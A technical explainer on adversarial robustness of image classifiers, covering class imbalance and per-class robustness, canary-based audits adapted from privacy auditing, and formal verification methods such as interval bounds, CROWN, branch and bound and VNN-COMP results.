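In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the examples. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) creates such data by removing training images from CIFAR-10. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, so if the largest class has 5,000 images, a ratio of 50 leaves the smallest with 100. The paper compares ordinary adversarial training with its own method, RoBal, which gives rare classes a wider safety margin during training and stops the length of a class's weight vector from affecting that class's score. Both are tested using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

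| Imbalance ratio | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Under attack, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RoBal | Under attack, RoBal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.45% | 35.51% | 81.20% | 38.90% |
| 20 | 74.09% | 32.02% | 78.49% | 37.58% |
| 50 | 62.33% | 28.15% | 73.93% | 32.70% |
| 100 | 56.72% | 25.97% | 68.07% | 28.97% |

Higher imbalance ratios also mean fewer training images, which could lower accuracy regardless of balance. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a network on a balanced dataset with the same number of images as the long-tailed one. It did somewhat worse on every class than a network trained on the full balanced dataset. The long-tailed network's accuracy fell from the common classes to the rare ones, with and without an attack, but it was more robust on the most common classes than the network trained on the full dataset. A shortage of data alone would not make a network more robust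 on any class, so this is good evidence that the long-tailed network was biased toward common classes.

The choice of rare classes strengthens that conclusion. The long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 keeps the most images of the first classes on the dataset's list and the fewest of the last, ships and trucks. Xu and colleagues found ships to be among the easiest classes, and trucks score well in most of the models Shah and colleagues tested, so intrinsic difficulty is a poor explanation for their decline. Cats, the hardest class, have the fourth-most images, which partly protects them.

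Some remedies only appear to work. One divides each class's final-layer weights by a power of its number of training images. At a ratio of 50, this raised accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.15% to 28.23%. The division brought the class scores so close together that PGD's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction at every step, so the attack did little more than a single-step attack would. Auditors should check any reported gain from rebalancing with an attack that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

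Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from class imbalance and how much from a lack of examples. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, attribute it mainly to scarcity, although their remedy, a teacher model trained on a balanced subset, addresses both. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, combined a loss that corrects for class size with data augmentation (varied copies of the training images). This scored 6.66 percentage points higher than RoBal under AutoAttack, which they attribute to the greater diversity of examples. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, attribute the problem to a training objective skewed by the common classes, and correct it by adjusting the size of the perturbations during training. These explanations are compatible,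 since a class with 100 images has both few examples and little weight in the loss.

### Certified accuracy by class

Certified accuracy also varies between classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) certified CIFAR-10 models by classifying many noisy copies of each image, a method that a later section explains. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, one standard model had a certified accuracy of 60.0% overall and 32% on its worst class. At a radius of 1.0, with stronger noise, the figures were 23.4% and 2%.

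Their remedy penalises the patterns of confusion that contribute most to worst-class error. It raised the first worst-class figure from 32% to 42% and left the overall figure at 60.0%. But each class had only 50 test images, so the gain amounts to five images, and the 95% confidence interval for the original 32% is about 21% to 46%. Worst-class figures also improved in most of the other settings, so a real effect is more likely than this comparison alone would suggest.

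The lowest of several noisy results also tends to be too low. If all ten classes had a true certified accuracy of 60%, the lowest score from ten samples of 50 images each would average about 49%. The observed 32% is well below that, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Jin and colleagues identified the worst class before applying their remedy and then retested only that class. A different class could have become the worst after the remedy.

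### Separating rarity from difficulty

An auditor who can retrain the model can test whether a class is weak because it is rare. The simplest test is to retrain on balanced data with the same total number of examples, as Wu and colleagues did. If the class recovers, imbalance or scarcity probably caused the weakness. If it stays weak, the class is probably inherently hard. Balancing by repeating the rare examples is a less reliable test, because the model may memorise them. In the same study, sampling rare classes more often cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.15% to 24.25%.

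An auditor can test whether a model is weak on a rare class partly because other classes outnumber it, and not only because it has few examples, by shrinking the other classes and retraining. Suppose a fraud model was trained on 500 frauds and 49,500 legitimate payments. The auditor keeps the 500 frauds and retrains with only 500 legitimate payments. If the model now resists more attacks on frauds, their small share of the training data was part of the problem, since the number of frauds did not change. The retrained model will probably make more mistakes on legitimate payments, so the test can help diagnose the weakness but may not produce a better model. With several classes, the auditor can also make each one rare in turn to see whether the weakness comes from rarity or from the class itself.

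Comparing clean and attacked error needs no retraining. Xu and colleagues split the error under attack into clean error and boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them:

error under attack = clean error + boundary error.

In the adversarially trained network, the boundary error, which is the error under attack minus the error on clean images, was 82.7 − 34.8 = 47.9 points for cats and 34.3 − 6.1 = 28.2 points for cars. The two classes were 48.4 points apart under attack, of which 28.7 points were already present on clean images and 19.7 were added by the attack. Among images the network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 73% of cats and 30% of cars. Separating clean error from boundary error shows whether a class needs better recognition or better protection against attack, but either kind of error can arise because the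 class is rare or because it is difficult.

Giving a weak class more weight may help less than expected. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the deer class's boundary error, that error fell but the clean error rose. Training the weak classes against larger perturbations worked better. Combining the two methods cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%, although they measured this only with PGD.

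### How many rare records a test needs

The zero-failure bound from the first section applies to each class separately, with n as the number of records tested in that class. If an attack had failed on all 1,000 records in the AURORA test, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would have been 0.3% overall, but 5.9% for the 49 records in class 3. For a class with eight records it would be 31%.

If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample needs about 29,900 payments to contain the 299 frauds that bring the bound below 1%, so sampling each class separately requires far fewer records. A claim about every class at once needs more records per class, because each additional class is another chance for a test to find no failures when the true failure rate is 1% or more. For ten classes, dividing the 5% error allowance equally raises the requirement to 528 records per class.

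A score meant to weight all classes equally can also underweight small ones. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* describes its certified accuracies as averages in which every class counts equally. In one dataset, four classes had 40 test records each and the fifth had eight. An equal average of these classes must be a multiple of 0.5%, but one reported result is 75.6%, which is 127 of the 168 records pooled together. Pooling gives the rare class a weight of under 5% instead of 20%. The equal average could be anywhere from 63.5% to 79.5%, depending on how many of the rare class's eight records the model classified correctly with a certificate.

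### Average, worst class or cost

The average measures how often the model fails if attacks are spread across the classes in the same proportions as the test data. It is the most precise of the three measures because it uses every record. But a fraudster alters only fraudulent records, and an intruder can choose whichever kind of intrusion is easiest to disguise.

The worst-class score is appropriate when an attacker can choose which class to target or when every class must be protected. Shah and colleagues propose a pass mark that every class must reach. However, the worst-class score rests on few records and treats all classes as equally important, so confusing two harmless classes can decide the result. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reports both overall and rare-class accuracy, while *TAET* (2025) proposes a separate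 measure, Balanced Robustness, for long-tailed data.

Shah and colleagues also propose a compromise that subtracts half the gap between the best and worst classes from the average. This score can rise when a model becomes less robust. With ten classes, weakening the best class by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.01 but shrinks the penalty by 0.05, so the model's score rises by 0.04.

Cost-weighted error multiplies the number of errors in each class by the cost of one such error, then adds the results. In the suspicion-score example, suppose a missed fraud costs $600 and a blocked legitimate payment costs $5. Honest customers do not disguise their payments, so the calculation uses clean error for them and error under attack for frauds. Per 1,000 payments, the model trained on equal classes would cost about $1,060, the standard model $3,360 and the adversarially trained one $5,420. Overall accuracy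 under attack ranks the three models in the opposite order.

However, the ranking depends on the cost assigned to each error. If blocking a legitimate payment cost more than about $111, the standard model would be cheaper than the one trained on equal classes, even though it misses more than three times as many attacked frauds. These costs are often uncertain or disputed, so an audit should publish the number of records and errors in each class, with and without the attack. Readers can then calculate all three measures and apply their own costs.

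## Training examples planted to expose weak points

An average over all test inputs can hide weak individual inputs as well as weak classes. Accuracy under attack counts every image that survives an attack the same way, however close it came to failing. To search for the weakest inputs, Jung and Szyller plant mislabelled training images, which they call canaries. The auditor gives a few training images wrong labels, trains the network with its usual defence, and measures how small a change to each canary restores its original label.

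### The model for this audit

The idea comes from audits of private training. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record has a limited effect on the result of a computation, such as a trained model. The parameter ε sets the limit and is unrelated to the perturbation size, which is also written ε. If someone inspects a model and guesses whether its training data included a particular record, the rate of correct "yes" guesses can be at most e^ε times the rate of incorrect ones, apart from a small correction.

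A single canary can refute a differential privacy guarantee. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21. They gave one image of a handwritten digit a wrong label, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their test reported the image as present in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. The claimed ε allows a ratio of only about 1.23. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79. The cause was a coding error that made the protective noise too small. Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found 13 violations in an audit of 12 open-source privacy libraries.

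Canaries also help measure the risk to the most exposed training records, which can be far higher than the average. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, attacked networks trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. The attack identified about 4% of all training images, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Measuring that worst case directly took 20,000 networks, whereas using 500 images with random wrong labels as canaries gave nearly the same result with 64 networks. Wrong labels work well because a network can fit a random label only by memorising the image, and memorisation makes it possible to detect that the image was in the training set.

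*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains that newer methods plant many canaries and need only one training run. The result depends heavily on which canaries the auditor chooses, according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026). An early study of memorisation, *The Secret Sharer* (2018), recommends highly unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and typical ones for estimating the average.

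The analogy with robustness fails in two ways. A privacy guarantee limits the risk to every record, so a single canary whose risk exceeds the limit refutes it, whereas one more failure does not contradict a reported accuracy under attack. A privacy guarantee also covers mislabelled records, while a robustness claim concerns whether the model answers correctly.

### Choosing and planting the canaries

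Jung and Szyller first train a reference network on the unaltered data. For each training image that it classifies correctly, they find the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus that of the runner-up. Their selection score estimates the lowest margin that an attacker could reach within an ℓ∞ limit of ε:

selection score = m − ε × (sum of the absolute values in the gradient of m).

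The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network. The linear classifier in the first section had a margin of 1 at the input (1, 0.2), and the absolute values of its weights add up to 7. At a limit of 0.15, the selection score is 1 − 0.15 × 7 = −0.05, the same score the attack reached.

The auditor takes the images with the lowest selection scores and replaces each correct label with the runner-up class, keeping no correctly labelled copy. If 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are canaries, the auditor relabels 500 images. The auditor then trains a new network with the defence under test and measures the share learned, which is the fraction of canaries that the network assigns to their planted class. The recovery rate is the fraction of these learned canaries for which a change within the limit restores the original label. Jung and Szyller search for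 that change with 20 steps of PGD aimed at the original class. The smallest limit at which the search succeeds is the canary's recovery radius.

### Results for adversarial training

The main experiments use ResNet-18, a common image network, with three kinds of adversarial training: standard, TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty if an attack changes the network's output. MART gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. The table shows results with 1% canaries and a limit of 8/255. The attack success rate counts only test images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

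| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Canaries learned | Recovery rate | Recovered, as a share of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

Under standard adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries had already recovered at a limit of 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses and reveal differences between defences with similar average scores, but they make no claim about the average input.

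The measurements are repeatable, but it is unclear what the recovery rate means. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the recovery rate under standard adversarial training stayed between 88% and 91%. It also changed little when the canaries were selected using different reference networks, although the selections from any two networks had only about a quarter of their images in common.

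How much the defences differ depends largely on which canaries are counted. TRADES has a much lower recovery rate than standard adversarial training, but the two are nearly level when all 500 canaries are included. They differ mainly in how readily they learn wrong labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. TRADES fitted almost all of them, while standard adversarial training failed to converge. Their explanation is that TRADES learns the clean images first, whereas training only on attacked images makes the gradients unstable. The recovery rates in the table therefore cover different sets of canaries.

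### Correcting an error and causing one

The 36.82% and 91.10% figures are success rates for different tasks, measured on different sets of images. The attack success rate is how often an attack makes the network misclassify ordinary test images that it otherwise gets right. The recovery rate is how often a change makes the network correctly classify training images that were chosen for being near a class boundary and that it now gets wrong.

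In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied small changes to a misclassified image that make the network classify it correctly. On adversarially trained networks, these changes succeeded far more often than attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. A high recovery rate would therefore be unsurprising even if the canaries were ordinary errors.

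In a control experiment that supports the same conclusion, Jung and Szyller paired each canary with an unaltered training image from the same class with a similar selection score. The network, trained with standard adversarial training, still assigned 119 of the 500 controls to the runner-up class. All but one of the 119 (99.16%) recovered. Their average radius was 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for canaries, so ordinary errors on similar images were even easier to correct than planted ones.

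Jung and Szyller interpret this as evidence that the selection score finds naturally vulnerable images and that planting a wrong label exposes their weakness more often. But the network had misclassified the 119 controls before anyone altered them. An evaluator can find such errors by measuring clean accuracy.

### Weak inputs or weakly learned labels

A small change may also restore a canary's correct label because the network barely learned the wrong one. Suppose inputs lie along a line, with class A below 0 and class B above it, and an image of class B sits at 1. An attacker would have to move it by 1 to cause an error. The auditor relabels the image as A, and the network learns a small pocket of class A between 0.95 and 1.05. A change of just over 0.05 then restores the label B, although the image was very robust with its correct label.

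If the network instead learned a pocket from 0.5 to 1.5, the canary would be ten times harder to recover, but the network would also misclassify many more genuine B images. A low recovery rate can therefore indicate a worse network.

Real canaries start closer to the boundary than the image in this example, so either explanation could account for their easy recovery. Jung and Szyller provide some evidence by varying how many copies of each canary they put into the training data. The row for zero copies covers images that they selected in the same way but did not plant.

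| Copies of each canary | Canaries learned | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 65.88% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 65.60% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.60% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 35.88% |

Planting more copies of each canary made the wrong labels harder to reverse, which fits the idea that easy recovery came from weak learning. Part of the drop in recovery may instead arise because the larger groups of learned canaries probably include images farther from the boundary. Planting a single copy made almost no difference to the recovery rate.

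This experiment also casts doubt on the size of the headline result. It used the same defence and selection rule as the main test. Yet with one copy of each canary, the network learned 25.0% of them, compared with 67.4% in the main test, and the recovery rate was 65.6%, compared with 91.1%. Jung and Szyller do not explain the difference, which is far larger than the variation between training runs.

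Jung and Szyller came closer to separating the explanations by adding photographs from ImageNet, another image collection, to the training data of a TRADES network. With wrong labels, 38% to 72% of the learned photographs recovered, depending on the setting, while with correct labels, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded on only 8% to 29%. The two groups were not matched, but the gap suggests that wrong labels account for much of the high recovery rate.

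Another procedure in the study moves each learned canary towards the boundary with its original class, then retrains the network on the altered image. Two rounds raised the recovery rate for TRADES from 64% to 74%. This increase is little evidence of a new weakness, because an image that starts nearer to a boundary usually needs a smaller change to cross it.

Planted labels can also create weak points that the original network did not have. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, fitting even a small share of wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable on many genuine inputs because they lie close to mislabelled ones. In a simplified digit-recognition task from the same paper, most adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) suggests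 that random labelling errors increase this vulnerability more than natural ones. In the canary study, networks trained with and without canaries differed by no more than two percentage points in accuracy under attack, so any damage was probably local.

### Canaries and certificates

Jung and Szyller also audited two defences that provide certificates. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image and certifies an ℓ2 radius. CROWN-IBP certifies an ℓ∞ radius by computing bounds on the network's scores. The results for these two defences are also for 1% canaries.

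| Defence | Canaries learned | Recovery rate | Mean certified radius, regular images | Mean certified radius, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 46.80% | 26.92% | 0.449 | 0.061 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.80% | 31.71% | 0.0459 | 0.0090 |

The analogy with privacy holds better here because a certificate is a guarantee about an individual input. One recovery inside a positive certified radius would have contradicted a certificate, and none occurred. This result is consistent with valid certificates, but a 20-step search that finds nothing is weak evidence that they are valid. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, so no recovery could have contradicted their certificates.

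The smaller radii on canaries are harder to interpret. A certificate can cover a wrong prediction, so a learned canary's certified radius is the distance within which the network is guaranteed to keep giving the planted, wrong answer. If the network had barely learned the bad label, that radius would probably be small. The way the canaries were selected could also explain the gap, because they were compared with regular images and not with correctly labelled images that had equally low selection scores.

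### The control that would decide

It is not yet known whether images like the canaries are weak when they have correct labels. An auditor could test this on genuine inputs, without planting anything, by training the network on the selected images with their correct labels, attacking the ones it classifies correctly, and doing the same with random training images from the same classes. If attacks on the selected images succeed about as often as canaries recover, and at similarly small limits, the selection score finds real weak points. If they succeed about as often as attacks on the random images, the wrong labels explain most of the recovery rate.

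Jung and Szyller nearly ran this experiment, since their 500 controls kept their correct labels. But they report recovery only for the 119 controls that the network assigned to the runner-up class. Attacking the controls that the network classified correctly would need no further training, and their search on 500 canaries took only 36 seconds. Repeating the attack on test images with low selection scores would show whether the weakness extends beyond the training data.

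Evidence about the worst inputs also has to take a different form in robustness than in privacy. Any classifier over a continuous range of inputs has a boundary between classes, and an arbitrarily small change can push inputs right beside it into another class. The worst possible input therefore has a radius of essentially zero in good and bad networks alike. Counting how many genuine inputs fail at each perturbation limit is more informative. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that breaks each input. If two networks both keep 50% accuracy at 8/255, but one has already lost 30% of its inputs at 1/255 and the other only 5%, the first has many more fragile inputs.

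## Proving a radius for a small image network

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A deterministic verifier can settle the question for one input at a time by calculating how low the margin (the correct class's lead over the runner-up) could fall anywhere in the perturbation set. If the margin stays above zero, no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class.

### Interval bounds

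Suppose a tiny network takes a single number x and has the margin

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The original input is x = 0, and an attacker can move x anywhere from −1 to 1. One of the two ReLU terms is always zero and the other equals |x|, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5. A person can see this easily, but a verifier needs a method that also works with thousands of terms.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, records the lowest and highest value each unit could take and combines these ranges layer by layer. Each ReLU term here lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This result is inconclusive, because a negative lower bound does not show that the margin is ever negative. One term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1, but interval bounds treat them as if both could reach 1 at the same time.

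Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same holds between −1 and 0 with the terms swapped. The two halves cover every allowed input, which proves that the network's answer does not change within radius 1.

Loose bounds shrink the radius that a verifier can certify. For a limit of r, interval bounds without splitting give 1.5 − 2r, so they can certify only radii below 0.75, half the exact radius of 1.5.

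The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds for some hidden units. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

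λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels out and the total is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is the exact answer, without any splitting.

Linear bounds do better because they preserve how each unit depends on the input. CROWN works backwards from the output of a deep network, replacing each layer in turn with linear bounds, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Finding the minimum of that function is as easy as it was for the linear classifier in the first section.

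The choice of λ matters when a ReLU term raises the margin. For the margin 0.2 + ReLU(x) − x/2 over the same range, setting λ to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.3, while setting it to 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0.2. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

### Branch and bound

Sometimes even the best lines are too loose. The margin

0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

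has a true minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.5. Interval bounds give −0.4 and the best choice of lines gives −0.15, so neither proves anything.

Branch and bound divides such a problem into cases and bounds each separately. Suppose the verifier splits on whether the unit ReLU(x) is on or off. If it is off, x is at most 0, the other unit is off too, and the margin is 0.6. If it is on, ReLU(x) equals x, and a slope of 0.5 for the other unit gives a lower bound of 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. If one had stayed below zero, the verifier would have split that case again.

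Much of the progress in this field has come from processing splits faster and needing fewer of them. α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, bounds thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Another tool, NeuralSAT, records combinations of on and off units that it finds to be impossible and skips other cases containing them.

Mixed-integer encoding hands the problem to general optimisation software instead. Each uncertain unit, with input z and output y, gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

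y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The software then searches for the inputs and switch settings with the lowest margin. This can be very slow on large networks, and α,β-CROWN uses it only on smaller ones.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every property given enough time. One of these qualities alone doesn't make a tool useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "proved" would be complete. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) describes a verifier with neither property as random guessing.

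Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete when used alone. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because fixing every unit as on or off leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of one such tool, PyRAT, as complete "given enough time".

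Every real run has a time limit, so an auditor may get no result instead of a proof or a counterexample. A proof is only as reliable as the verifier's software and its arithmetic, and verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, as a later section describes.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a specified kind of output. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and the same is true of finding the smallest harmful change. But a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, here a counterexample, is easy to check.

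To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translate a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n only when every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach n could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

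The translation also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues' formula for this step accidentally allows 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero. That expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 networks encoding 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

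### Aircraft networks: from days to minutes

Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It recommends no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

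With 300 units, there are 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The Reluplex method, which extends the standard simplex method for solving linear problems, avoids checking most of them. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. Only if repeated repairs fail does it split on that unit, which means considering its on and off cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

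The researchers proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found an input for which a network's advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining. Checking one property on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing in total, and the tool ran out of time on the other four.

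Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs. For one of them, the tool found a counterexample at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved that none existed at 0.025 in about ten minutes. The exact radius for that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly halving the gap would narrow the range. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a limit of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, because a larger perturbation set usually leaves more units uncertain.

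In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement. The networks are also unusually well suited to verification because they have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one would produce 2^3,072 boxes.

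### Six image classifiers in 2026

For the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. They use two network designs, CNN-7 and a wider version, each trained for two limits on CIFAR-10 and one on TinyImageNet. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the unresolved images to the certified ones, which gives the highest possible true robust accuracy.

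| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
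| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

If the tool's answers are correct, CNN-7's robust accuracy on these images at 8/255 is between 35.49% and 36.83%, and future attacks or verifiers can only narrow that range. At 2/255, the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so these results neither prove nor refute a claim that it is at least 65%.

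At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper limit, and the two networks' ranges overlap. The wide network may be less robust, or its proofs may just take longer. The same is true of the other two pairs, although at 8/255 the ranges overlap by less than half a point.

Unresolved images have to stay in the denominator. If an auditor dropped them, the wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 would rise from 60.28% to 70.4% only because the verifier had run out of time on the hard cases.

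Across the six networks, 2,994 images remained unresolved after about 35 days of computing time spent on them alone. More time might settle some of them. The competition used 60 problems from these networks, chosen to include many difficult ones, with an average limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN did best, settling 38 with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines PGD with linear bounds but does no splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Branch and bound therefore accounted for α,β-CROWN's proofs, which covered almost half the problems.

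Vibecheck came second on these problems, settling 33 of the 60, and second in the competition overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. AI agents are thus speeding up the writing of verifiers as well as the search for attacks.

### What certified training changes

Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the quantity that training minimises. In the simplest version, each training step calculates interval bounds on the class scores over the whole perturbation set, and uses them to work out the worst loss that those bounds allow. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The six networks used a method called MTL-IBP, which mixes this loss with the loss on images altered by an attack:

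loss = (1 − k) × attack loss + k × interval loss.

The weight k sets the balance between an attack, which underestimates the worst loss, and interval bounds, which overestimate it. A mixture of the two can therefore be closer to the true value than either alone.

The first worked example shows how this makes a network easier to verify. Give its two ReLU terms adjustable weights, so that the margin is

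1.5 − v × ReLU(x) − w × ReLU(−x).

For positive weights and x between −1 and 1, the interval bound is 1.5 − v − w, whereas the true minimum is 1.5 minus the larger weight. With both weights at 1, the bound is −0.5. If training reduces both to 0.5, the bound becomes 0.5, and the method that needs the least computation can prove the input robust. The true minimum also rises, from 0.5 to 1, so the network has become more robust as well as easier to verify.

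This example also suggests why accuracy falls. If v is 1 and w is 0.5, reducing w improves the interval bound but does not improve the true minimum. Training still pushes w down, even though that term may be necessary for telling some images apart. A network trained this way tends to react less to its inputs, including the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Certified training at 8/255 appears to reduce accuracy on clean images substantially. CNN-7 classifies only 57.19% of them correctly, while Xu and colleagues reported about 93% for a network with ordinary training and 84.5% for one with adversarial training. Those networks had a different design, so the gap of 27 to 36 points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to certified training. At 2/255 the gap from ordinary training is only about 8 to 10 points, but that guarantee covers much smaller changes to the image.

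The networks trained for 8/255 also had far fewer unresolved images than those trained for 2/255, even though a larger limit normally makes verification harder. This is probably because training for a larger limit relies more on the interval loss and so produces a simpler network. A network can therefore have few unresolved images and still have poor accuracy.

### Comparing with the best accuracy under attack

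*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, reports a best accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10. CNN-7's certified accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 is much lower, at 35.49%, but the two numbers do not establish that requiring a proof lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points.

The two figures describe different networks, and CNN-7's certified accuracy is a lower limit while the other network's 74% is an upper limit. CNN-7's true robust accuracy is at most 1.34 points above its certified accuracy. Nobody has established a useful lower limit for the other network, so in principle its true robust accuracy could be below 35%. That would require an attack far stronger than the standard ones, which is unlikely after years of testing similar networks. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the network with 74% is more robust, but the evidence for this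 is failed attacks rather than proof.

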